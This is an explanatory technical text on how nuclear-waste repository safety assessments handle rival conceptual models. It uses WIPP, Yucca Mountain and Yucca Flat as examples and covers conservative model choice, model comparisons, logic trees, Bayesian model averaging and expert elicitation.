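There is a simple mathematical argument for choosing the conservative model. If *P*ᵢ is the chance of exceeding a limit under model *M*ᵢ, and the model weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, then

Σ *w*ᵢ *P*ᵢ ≤ max *P*ᵢ

A weighted average can't be higher than the highest value in it, so a site that passes under its worst model passes under any set of weights. The applicant and regulator therefore don't have to agree on how likely each model is, which is a substantial advantage when there is no good evidence for choosing the weights. The same argument works for a limit on the mean dose.

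The argument holds only if the list of models includes the true worst case and analysts can tell which model is worst for the whole repository. If ten processes each have two possible models, there are 1,024 combinations. Choosing the more pessimistic model for each process separately gives the worst combination only if one choice does not reverse the effect of another.

The WIPP input WOXSTAT changes how strongly radioactive elements stick to the rock of the Culebra. In one setting, the median distribution coefficient (*K*d) is 0.26 cubic meters per kilogram for plutonium and about 10 for uranium. In the other, it is about 10 for plutonium and 0.015 for uranium. Plutonium moves more freely in the first setting and uranium in the second, so neither setting is pessimistic for both elements. Analysts would have to calculate the combined release to find out which is worse.

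Microbial gas creates a similar problem. More gas raises the pressure, which makes spallings more likely. But higher pressure should also reduce the flow of brine into the repository, leaving less for a direct brine release. Borehole permeability also has opposing effects, as described earlier.

Timing can also matter when the limit applies to the dose in any one year. Suppose packages fail steadily over 500,000 years in one corrosion model, while in another they start failing later but all fail within a 50,000-year span. For a long-lived element that escapes quickly, the second model could produce a peak dose about ten times higher, because the same amount comes out in a tenth of the time. This could happen even though the first model looks more conservative because its packages start to fail earlier.

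Choosing the conservative model also distorts sensitivity analysis. In the two-model example from the previous section, suppose the pessimistic model B deserves only a 10 percent weight. An analyst who used B alone would overstate the chance of exceeding the limit about tenfold, which errs on the safe side. But the reported variance would be the same as with model A alone and would omit the part that comes from doubt about the model. The sensitivity ranking would then not show that deciding between A and B is the most useful research.

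This may have affected the Yucca Mountain ranking. The temperature dependence of Alloy 22 corrosion was one of the three most important inputs over a million years, in a model whose corrosion rate never falls with time. If the rate does fall, corrosion might contribute much less to the dose and rank lower. The ranking is correct for the model DOE used, but it may be misleading about what controls the dose at the real site.

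Helton and colleagues, writing about WIPP, advised against this kind of pessimism. They wanted an honest account of what the project knew, which neither overestimated nor underestimated the uncertain inputs. Without one, they wrote, the results of uncertainty and sensitivity analyses are difficult to interpret and use. They were discussing values for variables, but the advice applies equally to models, since some of their variables were switches between models.

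The WIPP analysts' own assessment did not follow the advice completely. It used a brine inflow model chosen partly because its results covered those of rival models, and a spallings model that turned out to overestimate releases. These choices probably did little harm to the compliance decision, because the site passed by a wide margin. They matter more for deciding what to study next. For that, analysts could run the realistic rival models separately and keep the conservative model for the comparison with the release limit.

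## How much do results change when rival models of one site are compared?

Rival models of one site sometimes give nearly the same result and sometimes differ by a factor of 100 or more. In one set of runs for Yucca Mountain, changing an assumption about how dissolved elements enter the rock raised the dose by 50 percent, while removing the assumption that plutonium sticks to minerals raised it about a hundredfold. Most of the comparisons come from Nevada, where water must pass through hundreds of meters of fractured rock between a repository and the water table.

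### Six models of a hypothetical site

Sandia National Laboratories made some of the earliest comparisons. In 1990 Gallegos set out to measure how rival models affect the total release from a repository at a hypothetical site in unsaturated, fractured tuff, the kind of rock that makes up Yucca Mountain. Tuff is compacted volcanic ash, and it is unsaturated where air fills part of the pore space.

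Two years later, Gallegos's *An investigation of the impact of conceptual model uncertainty* compared six one-dimensional models of such a site. The models differed only in their basic assumptions. They used the same equations, numerical methods, data and parameter ranges, and none included future disruptions such as drilling. Gallegos calculated a CCDF of the total release to the water table for each model and found that the choice of assumptions could significantly affect the curve.

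Because everything else was the same, Gallegos could attribute most of the difference between the curves to the assumptions. But an analyst at a real site would calibrate each model to local measurements, which might bring some of the results closer together. The study also stopped at the water table. Rock beyond that point might retain most of an element regardless of how it got there, so a large difference at the water table could become a small one at the site boundary.

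### Water in the pores or water in the cracks?

*TSPA 1991* (Barnard, Wilson and colleagues, 1992), Sandia's 1991 assessment of Yucca Mountain, was the project's first to use random sampling. It compared two models of how water moves down through the unsaturated rock because the site data were incomplete.

The composite-porosity model treats the fractures and the rock between them (the matrix) as a single material. It assumes that water in a fracture and water in the neighboring pores quickly reach the same pressure. The pores are very fine, so they draw water in by capillary suction, and fractures carry little water until the pores are nearly full. At low flow rates, water therefore moves slowly through the whole rock mass, where minerals can hold back many radioactive elements.

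In the weeps model, water runs down isolated fractures without entering the rock on either side. Most of the rock and most of the waste packages stay dry. A package under a flowing fracture gets much more water than it would in the composite-porosity model, and any waste that dissolves can travel down quickly, with little rock to stick to.

Suppose 1 millimeter of water a year moves down through the mountain. If it spreads evenly, each square meter receives 1 liter a year. If the moving water fills a tenth of the rock's volume, it descends 1 centimeter a year and takes 30,000 years to reach a water table 300 meters below. If the same water runs only through fractures in 1 percent of the area, each square meter there receives 100 liters a year, and the water might reach the water table in decades or less.

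*Progression of performance assessment modeling for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Wilson and Sevougian, 2014) reports that the analysts in the 1991 calculation used Latin hypercube samples of 300 or 1,000 sets of inputs and calculated the total release over 10,000 years at a boundary 5 kilometers away. Barnard and colleagues plotted a separate overall CCDF for each model, and another set of curves that combined the two models using three weightings. Readers could therefore see the effect of the choice of model separately from that of the parameters.

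The choice of water model also affected gas releases. Spent fuel contains carbon-14, which can escape as carbon dioxide and rise through the mountain to the surface. Rechard and colleagues say that gas releases in this assessment were much larger than groundwater releases. In *Gas Flow and Transport*, Wilson and Barnard used the same gas-flow calculation with both water models, but the results could still differ because the release of carbon-14 from a package depended on contact with liquid water.

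Two models with the same total flow of water could give different results on whether the site complies with the EPA limit, depending on how many packages the water reaches. The limit they used was 0.1 curie of carbon-14 per metric ton of heavy metal, and the amount available for release in the model was between 0.58 and 0.65 curie, about six times the limit. Carbon-14 alone could exceed the limit if water reached nearly all the packages, but not if it reached fewer than about 15 percent of them and the dry ones released nothing.

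In 1992, Congress changed the compliance measure for Yucca Mountain from total release to dose, so the difference in total release between the two models was no longer a guide to how much they differed in dose.

### What happened when the estimated flow of water rose

The composite-porosity model is most plausible when little water moves through the mountain. Detailed flow calculations in the 1991 assessment included rates of 0.01 and 1 millimeter a year. By 2002, NRC staff and their contractors were sampling present-day infiltration from a range of 4 to 13 millimeters a year. At these rates, some rock layers cannot carry all the water through their pores, and the excess flows into fractures.

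Their calculation therefore compared the flow of water with the hydraulic conductivity of the matrix in each layer, instead of using one of the 1991 models for the whole mountain. It sent water through the pores of the matrix if the matrix could carry it, and through fractures if not. In a run with every input at its mean value, water from the area holding about 48 percent of the waste reached the water table in 11 to 21 years, mainly through fractures. Under the rest of the repository, the more permeable Calico Hills vitric unit kept water in the matrix, and the trip took 200 to 700 years.

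For elements that do not stick to rock, such as iodine and technetium, this difference had little effect on the dose in the first 10,000 years. In the same run, waste packages released nothing for about 8,100 years, and water took another 570 years on average to travel from beneath the mountain to the people who might drink it, so a few hundred years more or less in the rock above the water table changed the total only slightly. The difference was much larger for elements that do stick, because the matrix could hold them for more than 10,000 years while the fractures barely slowed them.

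### The NRC staff's alternative models

The same project produced one of the most extensive comparisons of rival models for Yucca Mountain. Mohanty, Codell and colleagues (2002), in *System-Level Performance Assessment of the Proposed Repository at Yucca Mountain*, began with a base case of 350 model runs that sampled 330 inputs. They averaged the dose across the runs at each point in time and took the highest average as their result. They then replaced parts of the base case with alternative models and repeated the calculation. These runs left out faults and volcanoes.

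The base case gave a peak average dose of 0.021 mrem a year in the first 10,000 years. All of it came from packages that were defective from the start, because no package corroded through in that time. In the run with mean inputs, 45 of the 8,877 packages were defective from the start.

| Alternative model | Effect on average dose compared with the base case |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, americium and thorium never stick to rock | Peak about 100 times higher |
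| Fuel dissolves faster in water rich in carbonate | About 3 to 7 times higher between 50,000 and 100,000 years |
| Dissolved elements do not diffuse from fractures into the matrix below the water table | Peak about 50 percent higher in the first 10,000 years |
| Dissolved elements have no solubility limit | Within about a factor of 10 for most of the first 10,000 years |
| Fractures funnel the water onto a quarter as many packages | Higher for about 5,000 years, then 2 to 4 times lower |
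| A new uranium mineral, schoepite, traps everything the fuel releases | Peak about 100 times lower |
| Metal cladding around the fuel protects 99 percent of it | Peak about 100 times lower |

Across the alternative models, the peak average dose in the first 10,000 years varied by a factor of about 10,000. Parameters also had a large effect. In individual base-case runs, the peak dose ranged from effectively zero to 1.15 mrem a year. That range is even wider, but it is not directly comparable with the range between models, which is based on averages that have already smoothed out most of the effect of the parameters.

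In the model in which plutonium, americium and thorium never stick, the average dose peaked at roughly 2 mrem, higher than the dose in any of the 350 base-case runs. An analyst who looked only at the spread of the base case would therefore have seen no dose as large as this average.

Both values are far below the 15 mrem limit for the first 10,000 years. But over 100,000 years the base case peaked at about 10 mrem, so a hundredfold increase would raise the average to around 1,000 mrem, ten times the limit for that period. Mohanty and colleagues present their results as illustrations that do not indicate whether the repository would be safe, but a difference of this size could change a decision.

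In the base case, plutonium travels about 13,000 times more slowly than water in the gravel and sand south of the mountain, so almost none of it arrives within 100,000 years. In the alternative model, it moves as fast as the water. The analysts made this change by setting *K*d to zero, so in the code the rival model differs only in a parameter value. But it approximates plutonium carried on colloids that the rock does not filter out, which is a different physical process from ordinary dissolved transport.

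Removing diffusion into the matrix had much less effect, because most of the dose in the first 10,000 years came from iodine and technetium, which do not stick to the inner surfaces of the rock. Diffusion mainly delays elements that do stick, such as neptunium, which arrived 3,600 years earlier without it. Mohanty and colleagues found that a 10 percent change in the mean of an influential parameter's distribution could raise the risk by as much as 150 percent, so in this case a modest error in one parameter could matter more than the choice of model.

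Some of the extreme results reflect little disagreement among experts. The hundredfold reduction from cladding follows almost directly from the analysts' decision to model only 1 percent of the fuel as exposed. Mohanty and colleagues consider the schoepite model possibly too optimistic, because the mineral is unlikely to trap iodine or technetium. The model in which plutonium never sticks represents the worst case for colloid transport along the whole route. The full factor of 10,000 is therefore better read as a test of which assumptions matter than as a range of equally believable doses.

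A smaller difference can also matter more if it affects a larger part of the risk. Volcanic activity raised the peak risk in the first 10,000 years to 0.35 mrem a year, after allowing for its low probability. The base-case model used the width of the volcanic vent to estimate how many packages an eruption would hit. Models based on the physics of flowing magma could increase the risk tenfold, to perhaps 3.5 mrem, which is more than the roughly 2 mrem that results from assuming that plutonium moves freely in groundwater.

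### Twenty-five models of northern Yucca Flat

Yucca Flat (not to be confused with Yucca Mountain) is a valley on the former Nevada Test Site, where the United States tested nuclear weapons. Three underground tests between 1962 and 1966 left radioactive material in granite just north of the valley, and DOE needed to know how much of it groundwater could carry into the valley.

*A Model-Averaging Method for Assessing Groundwater Conceptual Model Uncertainty* (Ye, Pohlmann and colleagues) combines five estimates of recharge with five interpretations of the geology to make 25 models. Recharge is the rain and snowmelt that reach the groundwater. One estimate came from a simple relationship with precipitation, two from simulations of water soaking into the ground, and two from the amount of chloride in the water. The geological interpretations differed over features such as the shape of a large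 fault and whether a barrier blocks flow from the north.

All 25 models were plausible, and a panel of experts had found no justification for keeping just one. Ye and colleagues calibrated each model and then varied its hydraulic conductivities at random to see how uncertain its predictions were. They calculated water levels and the flow of water into Yucca Flat. Calculating these is a step toward a release estimate, but the comparison did not include the movement of radioactive material.

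Differences between the models contributed much more to the variance of the predictions than the parameters within each model. The geological interpretation also affected the predictions more than the recharge estimate. Changing the shape of the fault altered the flow at all depths of the modeled area, while changing the recharge estimate affected only the upper layers. A project that compared five recharge estimates but kept a single geological interpretation would have missed most of the uncertainty.

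The study probably understates the effect of parameters. Ye and colleagues varied only hydraulic conductivity, and they kept values outside the northern Yucca Flat area fixed. Including other uncertain parameters would have increased the variance within each model. The variance between models also depends on the model weights, which the team spread fairly evenly. Both choices affect the gap between the two variances, but the calibrated models' predicted flows differed considerably even before weighting.

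The comparison also helped with planning measurements. The area had 50 measurements of water level and nine of changes in water level. Most fitted all the models about equally well, and five of the water levels were the most useful for distinguishing the models. More wells in the low-lying trough, where the models agreed, would have helped little in choosing among them. Ye and colleagues recommend collecting data farther up the flow path, where the predictions diverge.

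*Conceptual uncertainty assessment for a catchment scale model* (2008) describes a groundwater model built for Belgium's studies of geological disposal. The model's calibrated value for a clay layer disagreed with a measured value. After testing different parameter choices, layer thicknesses and shapes for the clay, the researchers concluded that the layer must resist flow less in some places than the model assumed. They recommended looking for those places at the site.

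### Eleven teams and one experiment

In Nevada, one group of analysts usually built or ran all the models in a comparison. The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company instead organized a test in which 11 teams modeled the same underground experiment with their own assumptions and software. Researchers ran the experiment at the Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory in Sweden to study what happens where bentonite clay meets the surrounding rock.

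Many repository designs place bentonite clay around the waste packages. The clay swells as it absorbs water and seals the gaps, so designers need to know how long it will take to become wet. That time depends on both the clay and the surrounding rock, because dry clay draws in water but the rock may supply it slowly or through only a few fractures.

The wetting times from the 11 teams covered a considerably wider range than those from any single model. The teams also disagreed about whether the clay or the rock influenced the result more. That disagreement affects research as well as prediction, because one team's results would be a reason for more tests on the clay and another's for mapping more fractures.

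The evidence, the teams' prior knowledge of the system and what their software could represent all influenced which processes they included. Not all of those processes had enough data to support a defensible result. So the range of wetting times partly reflects differences in tools and experience. The range is still useful to know, because a repository project that hires one team relies on that team's tools and experience as well as its scientific judgment.

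### Why the true range could be wider

Models in the same comparison usually share many assumptions, and the spread between their results cannot reveal an error in those assumptions. All 25 Yucca Flat models used the same regional framework, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it contained other kinds of model uncertainty that they did not examine. The NRC alternatives all ran within one computer code. In the 1991 assessment, both carbon-14 calculations treated the matrix and fractures as a single material for gas, even though the weeps model kept the water in separate fractures.

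Changing one assumption at a time can also miss the effects of changing several together. In the NRC base case, a damaged package had to fill with water like a bathtub before it could release anything. Removing the solubility limits from this model made only a moderate difference. When the analysts also let water drip straight through the package, the average dose rose by a factor of 10 to 100 between about 2,700 and 7,000 years. Part of that increase came from the dripping model itself, which releases material earlier, but the example still shows that the effect of one change can depend on which other models the analyst has chosen.

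Adding models does not fix this if they all come from the same data and the same way of thinking. Twenty-five models that combine five recharge estimates with five geological interpretations contain only ten separate components, and several of those are variations on one another. For example, the two chloride estimates differ only in whether they exclude recharge below a certain elevation. Eleven independent teams are more likely to disagree about basic assumptions, but they may still work from the same textbooks and leave out the same process.

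These comparisons are also of limited use for judging WIPP, even though a hundredfold increase in releases would exceed its eightfold margin. The largest differences at Yucca Mountain came from models of how fuel dissolves and how groundwater carries radioactive elements over long distances. A comparison more relevant to WIPP's drilling releases would use rival models of how drilling fluid erodes the waste and how gas and brine push material up the hole.

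## Can rival models be given probabilities and combined?

Analysts have given rival models probabilities and combined their results for volcanoes at Yucca Mountain and for groundwater at the Nevada Test Site. The probabilities come from experts' judgment, from how well each model fits past measurements, or from both. The arithmetic is easy, but the probabilities can change enormously with the method of calculating them, and a model that nobody has listed gets a probability of zero.

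### Logic trees

A logic tree breaks a model down into the choices that went into it. Each fork is a question, such as which region's volcanoes to count, and each branch is a possible answer. An expert gives the branches at a fork probabilities that add up to 1. A path through the whole tree is one complete model, and its weight is the product of the probabilities along the path.

DOE sponsored a study of this kind, completed in 1996, to estimate how often a dike (a sheet of magma that has pushed up through a crack) would cut through the Yucca Mountain repository. According to Geomatrix Consultants' *The Yucca Mountain probabilistic volcanic hazard analysis project*, the study used a panel of ten experts to make sure it considered a wide range of approaches. The project team questioned the experts individually and then combined the results.

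The simplest model in the Civilian Radioactive Waste Management System's *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* needs only a few numbers. Suppose *N* volcanic events occurred in a region of area *A* over *T* years, and future events are equally likely anywhere in that region. The yearly frequency of an event within a repository of area *a* is then

*ν* = (*N* / *T*) × (*a* / *A*)

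Experts can disagree about almost every term. They can draw the region differently, count different events, or think the rate changes with time. A dike that starts outside the repository may also be long enough to reach it. The analysts therefore repeated the calculation for every combination of branches in each expert's tree.

A hypothetical tree with two forks shows the procedure. The repository covers 5 square kilometers. At the first fork, the expert gives a probability of 0.4 to a small volcanic zone of 500 square kilometers and 0.6 to a large one of 5,000 square kilometers. At the second, the expert gives 0.7 to using eruptions from the last million years and 0.3 to using those from the last 5 million.

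| Zone | Record | Events | Weight of the path | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 million years | 4 | 0.28 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Small | 5 million years | 10 | 0.12 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Large | 1 million years | 8 | 0.42 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Large | 5 million years | 30 | 0.18 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The weighted mean is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ a year. The first path has 28 percent of the weight but contributes 62 percent of the mean, because its frequency is the highest.

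The real panel's distribution ran from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷ a year, with a mean of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 60 million, according to a summary co-written by Cline of the contractor Bechtel SAIC. The mean is about a sixth of the highest value but 160 times the lowest, so here too the models with high frequencies largely determined it. *A new way to ask the experts* (1996), an article in *Science*, describes a similar panel on earthquakes at Yucca Mountain.

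### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging starts with the same kind of judgment and then adjusts it using measurements. If Δ is the quantity to predict, *D* the data and *M*ₖ one of the models, then

p(Δ | *D*) = Σ p(Δ | *M*ₖ, *D*) p(*M*ₖ | *D*)

The left side is the combined prediction. On the right, each model's own prediction is multiplied by the model's weight after seeing the data, which comes from Bayes' rule:

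p(*M*ₖ | *D*) = p(*D* | *M*ₖ) p(*M*ₖ) / Σ p(*D* | *M*ₗ) p(*M*ₗ)

Here p(*M*ₖ) is the prior weight, usually an expert's opinion, and p(*D* | *M*ₖ) is the probability of the observed data under that model. Calculating the second term exactly means averaging over all the model's possible parameter values, which takes a great many runs of a slow groundwater program.

Hydrologists therefore often use a shortcut, the maximum-likelihood version set out in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combined Estimation of Hydrogeologic Conceptual Model and Parameter Uncertainty* (2004). They list the models, give each a prior weight, and calibrate all of them to the same data. They then calculate an information criterion for each calibrated model, which is a score that combines its misfit with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better. The analysts update the weights with the approximation

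p(*D* | *M*ₖ) ≈ exp(−IC*ₖ* / 2)

Finally, they vary each model's parameters at random to get its range of predictions, then combine the ranges using the weights. If a site has no measurements of how the system behaves, the method uses the prior weights unchanged and amounts to a logic tree.

The exponential makes the weights very sensitive to the scores. With two models and equal priors, the worse model's weight depends on the difference between their scores as follows.

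| Difference in criterion | Weight of the worse model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 6 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 0.005% |

Two models can differ by 10 in the criterion even when they fit the data similarly well. For *N* measurements, the misfit part of the criterion is *N* ln(*S* / *N*), where *S* is the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by the measurement's reliability. With 59 measurements and equally complex models, a difference of 10 means that *S* is larger by a factor of exp(10/59), or about 18 percent, and the typical error is about 9 percent larger. With 5,000 measurements, an *S* just 0.2 percent larger would produce the same difference. The formula assumes that the measurements are independent evidence, but neighboring wells often have similar errors, so the evidence against the worse model may be much weaker than the difference implies.

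Some evidence shows that averaging can improve predictions. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, researchers tested it on 184 measurements of air permeability from six boreholes in fractured rock. They started with seven statistical models of how permeability varies from place to place, dropped three with negligible weights, and averaged the other four. They then removed one borehole's data at a time and predicted the missing values. The average did better than any single model on two measures of accuracy. This is a fair test of filling gaps between boreholes, but a repository prediction has to extend thousands of years beyond the data, and there are no measurements from that period to check it against.

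### The weights for the Yucca Flat models

Ye and colleagues used four information criteria to calculate weights for their 25 groundwater models of northern Yucca Flat, with the same calibrations for each criterion. Under each criterion, two models received almost all the weight. The table lists the three models that received substantial weight under at least one criterion.

| Criterion | Thrust-fault geology, infiltration recharge | Thrust-fault geology, chloride recharge | Base geology, infiltration recharge without runoff |
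|---|---|---|---|
| Akaike (AIC) | 42.4% | 57.6% | 0% |
| Akaike, corrected for small samples (AICc) | 23.9% | 76.1% | 0% |
| Bayesian (BIC) | 8.4% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Kashyap (KIC) | 65.9% | 0.2% | 33.8% |

The first model's weight ranges from 8 to 66 percent depending on the criterion, even though its fit stays the same. It has a slightly smaller misfit than the second model but two more calibrated parameters, and the criteria penalize extra parameters differently. AIC adds 2 for each parameter, while BIC adds the logarithm of the number of measurements, about 4.1 here.

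Two panels of experts had given much more even prior weights. The model they weighted most heavily, which combined the base geology with the full infiltration method, got 8.4 percent, about twice the average of 4 percent. With equal priors, its AIC score gives it a weight of about 1 in 4 million, even though its typical error is only about 28 percent larger than that of the similar model in the table's first column. Few hydrologists would consider 59 measurements enough to reject a model with that much confidence.

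Ye and colleagues did not accept these weights either. They thought two models were too few to represent the uncertainty, and the models that received the weight predicted higher flows than the average of all 25. They then used generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE), which treats many models as acceptable and scores them with an informal measure of fit. Their version makes each model's likelihood proportional to *S*⁻ᴱ, where the user chooses *E*. This gave every model a weight between 1 and 14 percent. The experts' favorite got 6 percent with equal priors and 13 percent with the panels' priors.

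Setting *E* to zero makes all the models equally likely, and a very large value gives all the weight to the best-fitting one. For 59 measurements, *E* = 29.5 would reproduce the misfit part of the formal criteria exactly. So the even weights came partly from a setting that the data did not determine, and Ye and colleagues chose the method after seeing the formal criteria's results. They do not call GLUE theoretically better, and they point out that it does not account for model complexity. Their choice is sensible for a site with sparse data, but it means that the weights ultimately depended on judgment.

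### Correcting one model instead of listing several

Zio and Apostolakis (1996), in *Two methods for the structured assessment of model uncertainty by experts*, compare two ways of helping experts express doubt about repository models. In the alternate-hypotheses method, the experts build a set of plausible hypotheses and judge how valid each one is. This leads to a weighted set of models like those above. In the adjustment-factor method, they choose one reference model and correct its predictions directly with an uncertain factor. In a simple form,

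*y* = *E* × *y*\*

where *y*\* is the reference model's prediction and *E* has a probability distribution that describes how wrong the model might be.

An adjustment factor avoids the work of building rival models, and it can allow for errors that nobody has modeled. But the experts need some basis for the distribution of *E*, and its shape can hide the most important possibility. In the earlier two-model example, model A had a 90 percent weight and model B, with releases a hundred times larger, had 10 percent. Suppose an analyst keeps only A and applies a factor that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and exactly reproduces the mean and variance of the combined result. The chance of exceeding the limit is then about 1 in 5,900, compared with 1 in 440 for the weighted pair. The difference arises because the factor spreads the uncertainty smoothly around A's results and doesn't reproduce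 the separate group of large releases under B.

Zio and Apostolakis tried the two methods on groundwater flow through unsaturated, fractured tuff. They treat both as sensitivity analysis tools that help structure the questioning of experts, a more modest use than calculating a final probability for a license. They followed a procedure from earthquake studies in which a "technical facilitator/integrator" runs the expert panel and combines its judgments.

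### Ranges of belief

In ordinary probability theory, an expert must divide all the weight among the models, even with no idea how to divide part of it. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the expert leave that part uncommitted. For example, an expert might put 50 percent on model A, 20 percent on model B, and leave 30 percent uncommitted between them. The belief in B is then 20 percent, which is the support for B alone. The plausibility of B is 50 percent, which also includes the uncommitted part. If B gives a 2.3 percent chance of exceeding a limit and A gives practically none, the overall chance is between about 0.5 and 1.1 percent.

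*A Comparison Between Probabilistic and Dempster‐Shafer Theory Approaches to Model Uncertainty Analysis* (Baraldi and Zio, 2010) applies both approaches to a model of water pressures at a repository site. Three experts judge the properties of the rock and how the water flows.

The range represents ignorance more honestly, but combining several experts' judgments can give badly wrong results. The standard rule multiplies the judgments, discards contradictory combinations, and rescales the rest. Suppose one expert puts 99 percent on A and 1 percent on C, while another puts 99 percent on B and 1 percent on C. The experts agree only in the combination where both choose C, so the rule gives C all the belief, even though both considered it very unlikely. Averaging the judgments would avoid this, and analysts should check how much the experts disagree before using the multiplying rule.

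### Reporting each model separately

Analysts can also present each model's result without any weights, as Sandia's 1991 assessment did when it plotted separate curves for its two water models. Readers then see the disagreement directly. If every model passes, nobody needs to argue about weights. If some pass and others fail, the regulator still has to decide how seriously to take the failures, and separate curves don't help with that. The number of curves can also mislead readers, who may trust a result more because five similar models share it.

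A break-even weight makes the decision easier without settling the probability. In the NRC staff's comparison for Yucca Mountain, the average dose over 100,000 years peaked at about 10 mrem in the base case and would be around 1,000 mrem if plutonium never stuck to rock. If both peaks came at the same time, the weighted mean would reach the 100 mrem limit when

10 (1 − *w*) + 1,000 *w* = 100

which gives *w* = 0.09. A regulator would then only have to judge whether the pessimistic model deserves more or less than 9 percent. That is a much easier question than whether it deserves 2 percent or 4. It works less well with many models, because there are then many combinations of weights at which the decision changes.

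### Does the list contain every model exactly once?

Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the listed models, so it assumes that exactly one of them is right. A real list omits some models and includes others that overlap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report states that a method like this is only as good as its set of alternatives, and that the updated weights are valid "only in a comparative, not in an absolute, sense". On this reading, a probability of 60 percent means that a model did better than its listed rivals, though it may still be wrong in a way they all share.

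That is a sound defense of the method, but a regulator cannot simply use comparative weights to judge whether a repository meets a limit on the probability of a release. The limit concerns what the repository will do, so the analyst also needs to argue that the list of models is good enough.

Overlap between models is easier to deal with. Equal weights for the five recharge estimates at Yucca Flat would give the infiltration and chloride approaches 40 percent each and the precipitation approach 20 percent, only because researchers had made two versions of each of the first two. A logic tree avoids this by weighting the three approaches first and then dividing each one's weight among its versions, though someone still has to decide which models count as versions of the same approach.

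### Do weights earned on past data hold for the far future?

A model's weight depends on how well it reproduces existing measurements, which may have little to do with the prediction. At the invented site used earlier, water levels would not change the weights of the pore and crack models, although the two models give enormously different travel times. Rojas, Feyen and Dassargues, in *Conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater modeling*, found a milder case in an invented aquifer whose true properties they knew. Sixteen water levels were not enough to distinguish between models that gave considerably different water budgets.

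Ye and colleagues faced a related problem because they had based their model weights on water levels, but the project needed to predict how radioactive material moves. They list the transfer of weights from flow to transport as an open issue, which the project had resolved only empirically.

Experts can respond by giving models different weights for different periods. In the *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), one expert considered models in which the rate of volcanic activity stays steady, increases, falls to a background level, or belongs to a new volcanic cycle, and weighted them differently for the next 10,000 years and the next million. This handles the problem openly, but weights for longer periods depend more on the expert's reasoning and less on any record.

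### Are ten experts really ten opinions?

Experts in one field read the same papers and often learn from the same teachers, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If every pair of judgments has a correlation of ρ, then *n* experts reduce the random error of the average only as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts would. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. A large panel's close agreement can therefore be weak evidence.

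The volcanic study interviewed its experts separately and used a varied panel, which can reduce the effect of one dominant speaker, but the experts still relied on much of the same evidence. According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation*, the 1996 panel mainly considered the past 5 million years of volcanic history and allowed for at least a few volcanoes buried under sediment near the site. A magnetic survey completed in 1999 then raised the possibility of more buried volcanoes. Recording the reasons behind each weight was useful here because DOE could go back to experts and ask what the new data changed.

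### What if the average matches none of the models?

If the 60-year crack model and the 147,000-year pore model are given equal weights, the mean travel time is about 73,500 years, which is far from what either model predicts. The usual reply to this problem is that analysts should average the probability distributions, as Bayesian averaging does, and show the whole result. The combined distribution has one group of values near 60 years and another near 147,000 years, so a reader can see that the mean falls between them, where there are no values.

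Plotting the distribution of doses doesn't change whether a repository complies if the regulation uses the mean. Suppose one model predicts a dose of 20 mrem around year 3,000 and almost nothing at other times, while another predicts the same dose around year 8,000. With equal weights, the mean dose curve has two peaks of about 10 mrem. The repository would meet a 15 mrem limit on the mean dose, although it would exceed that limit under either model alone.

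One argument for the averaged figure is that a person living in year 3,000 has an even chance of receiving 20 mrem, so their expected dose is 10 mrem. The Yucca Mountain rule also limits the mean dose in each year. But if the two models are the only possibilities, somebody will certainly receive more than 15 mrem. A regulator who wants to know that should also ask for the average of the two peak doses, which is 20 mrem.

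### The chance that the whole argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from reports that give a catastrophe a tiny probability. Such a figure, they argue, is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument,

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

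"Probing the Improbable" uses "not *A*" for any case in which the argument behind an estimate is unsound, which covers more than a missing conceptual model. It separates an argument into theory, model and calculation, because the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty leaves out faulty background theories and unnoticed arithmetic mistakes. WIPP had a calculation error when analysts fed the wrong files into a program for the 2004 assessment. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a model failure. It released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

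Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated probability is extremely small, almost any value it could take if the argument is flawed will be higher, although extra doubt could in principle lower a probability as well as raise it. They also accept that no argument can remove the second term completely, but a further argument that fails independently of the original makes it smaller. A study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, argued that they would decay, that they could not lose their charge if they didn't decay, and that existing stars rule out dangerous ones even if both claims are wrong. A repository's lines of evidence can work the same way if they don't all depend on the same conceptual model of the rock.

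### Can anyone estimate the remainder?

The remainder is the second term of the formula, the part of the risk that comes from errors in the argument. It has two factors, and there is substantial evidence for only one of them.

Ord and colleagues use the retraction rate of papers as a rough lower bound on the chance that an argument is flawed. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also estimate the chance of a flaw from the number of steps in an argument. One safety argument for an earlier particle collider had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw, far above the argument's own risk estimate of less than 2 in a billion a year. That collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument.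 Bredehoeft's figure of surprises in 20 to 30 percent of analyses is more relevant to groundwater models, but it has the weaknesses described earlier.

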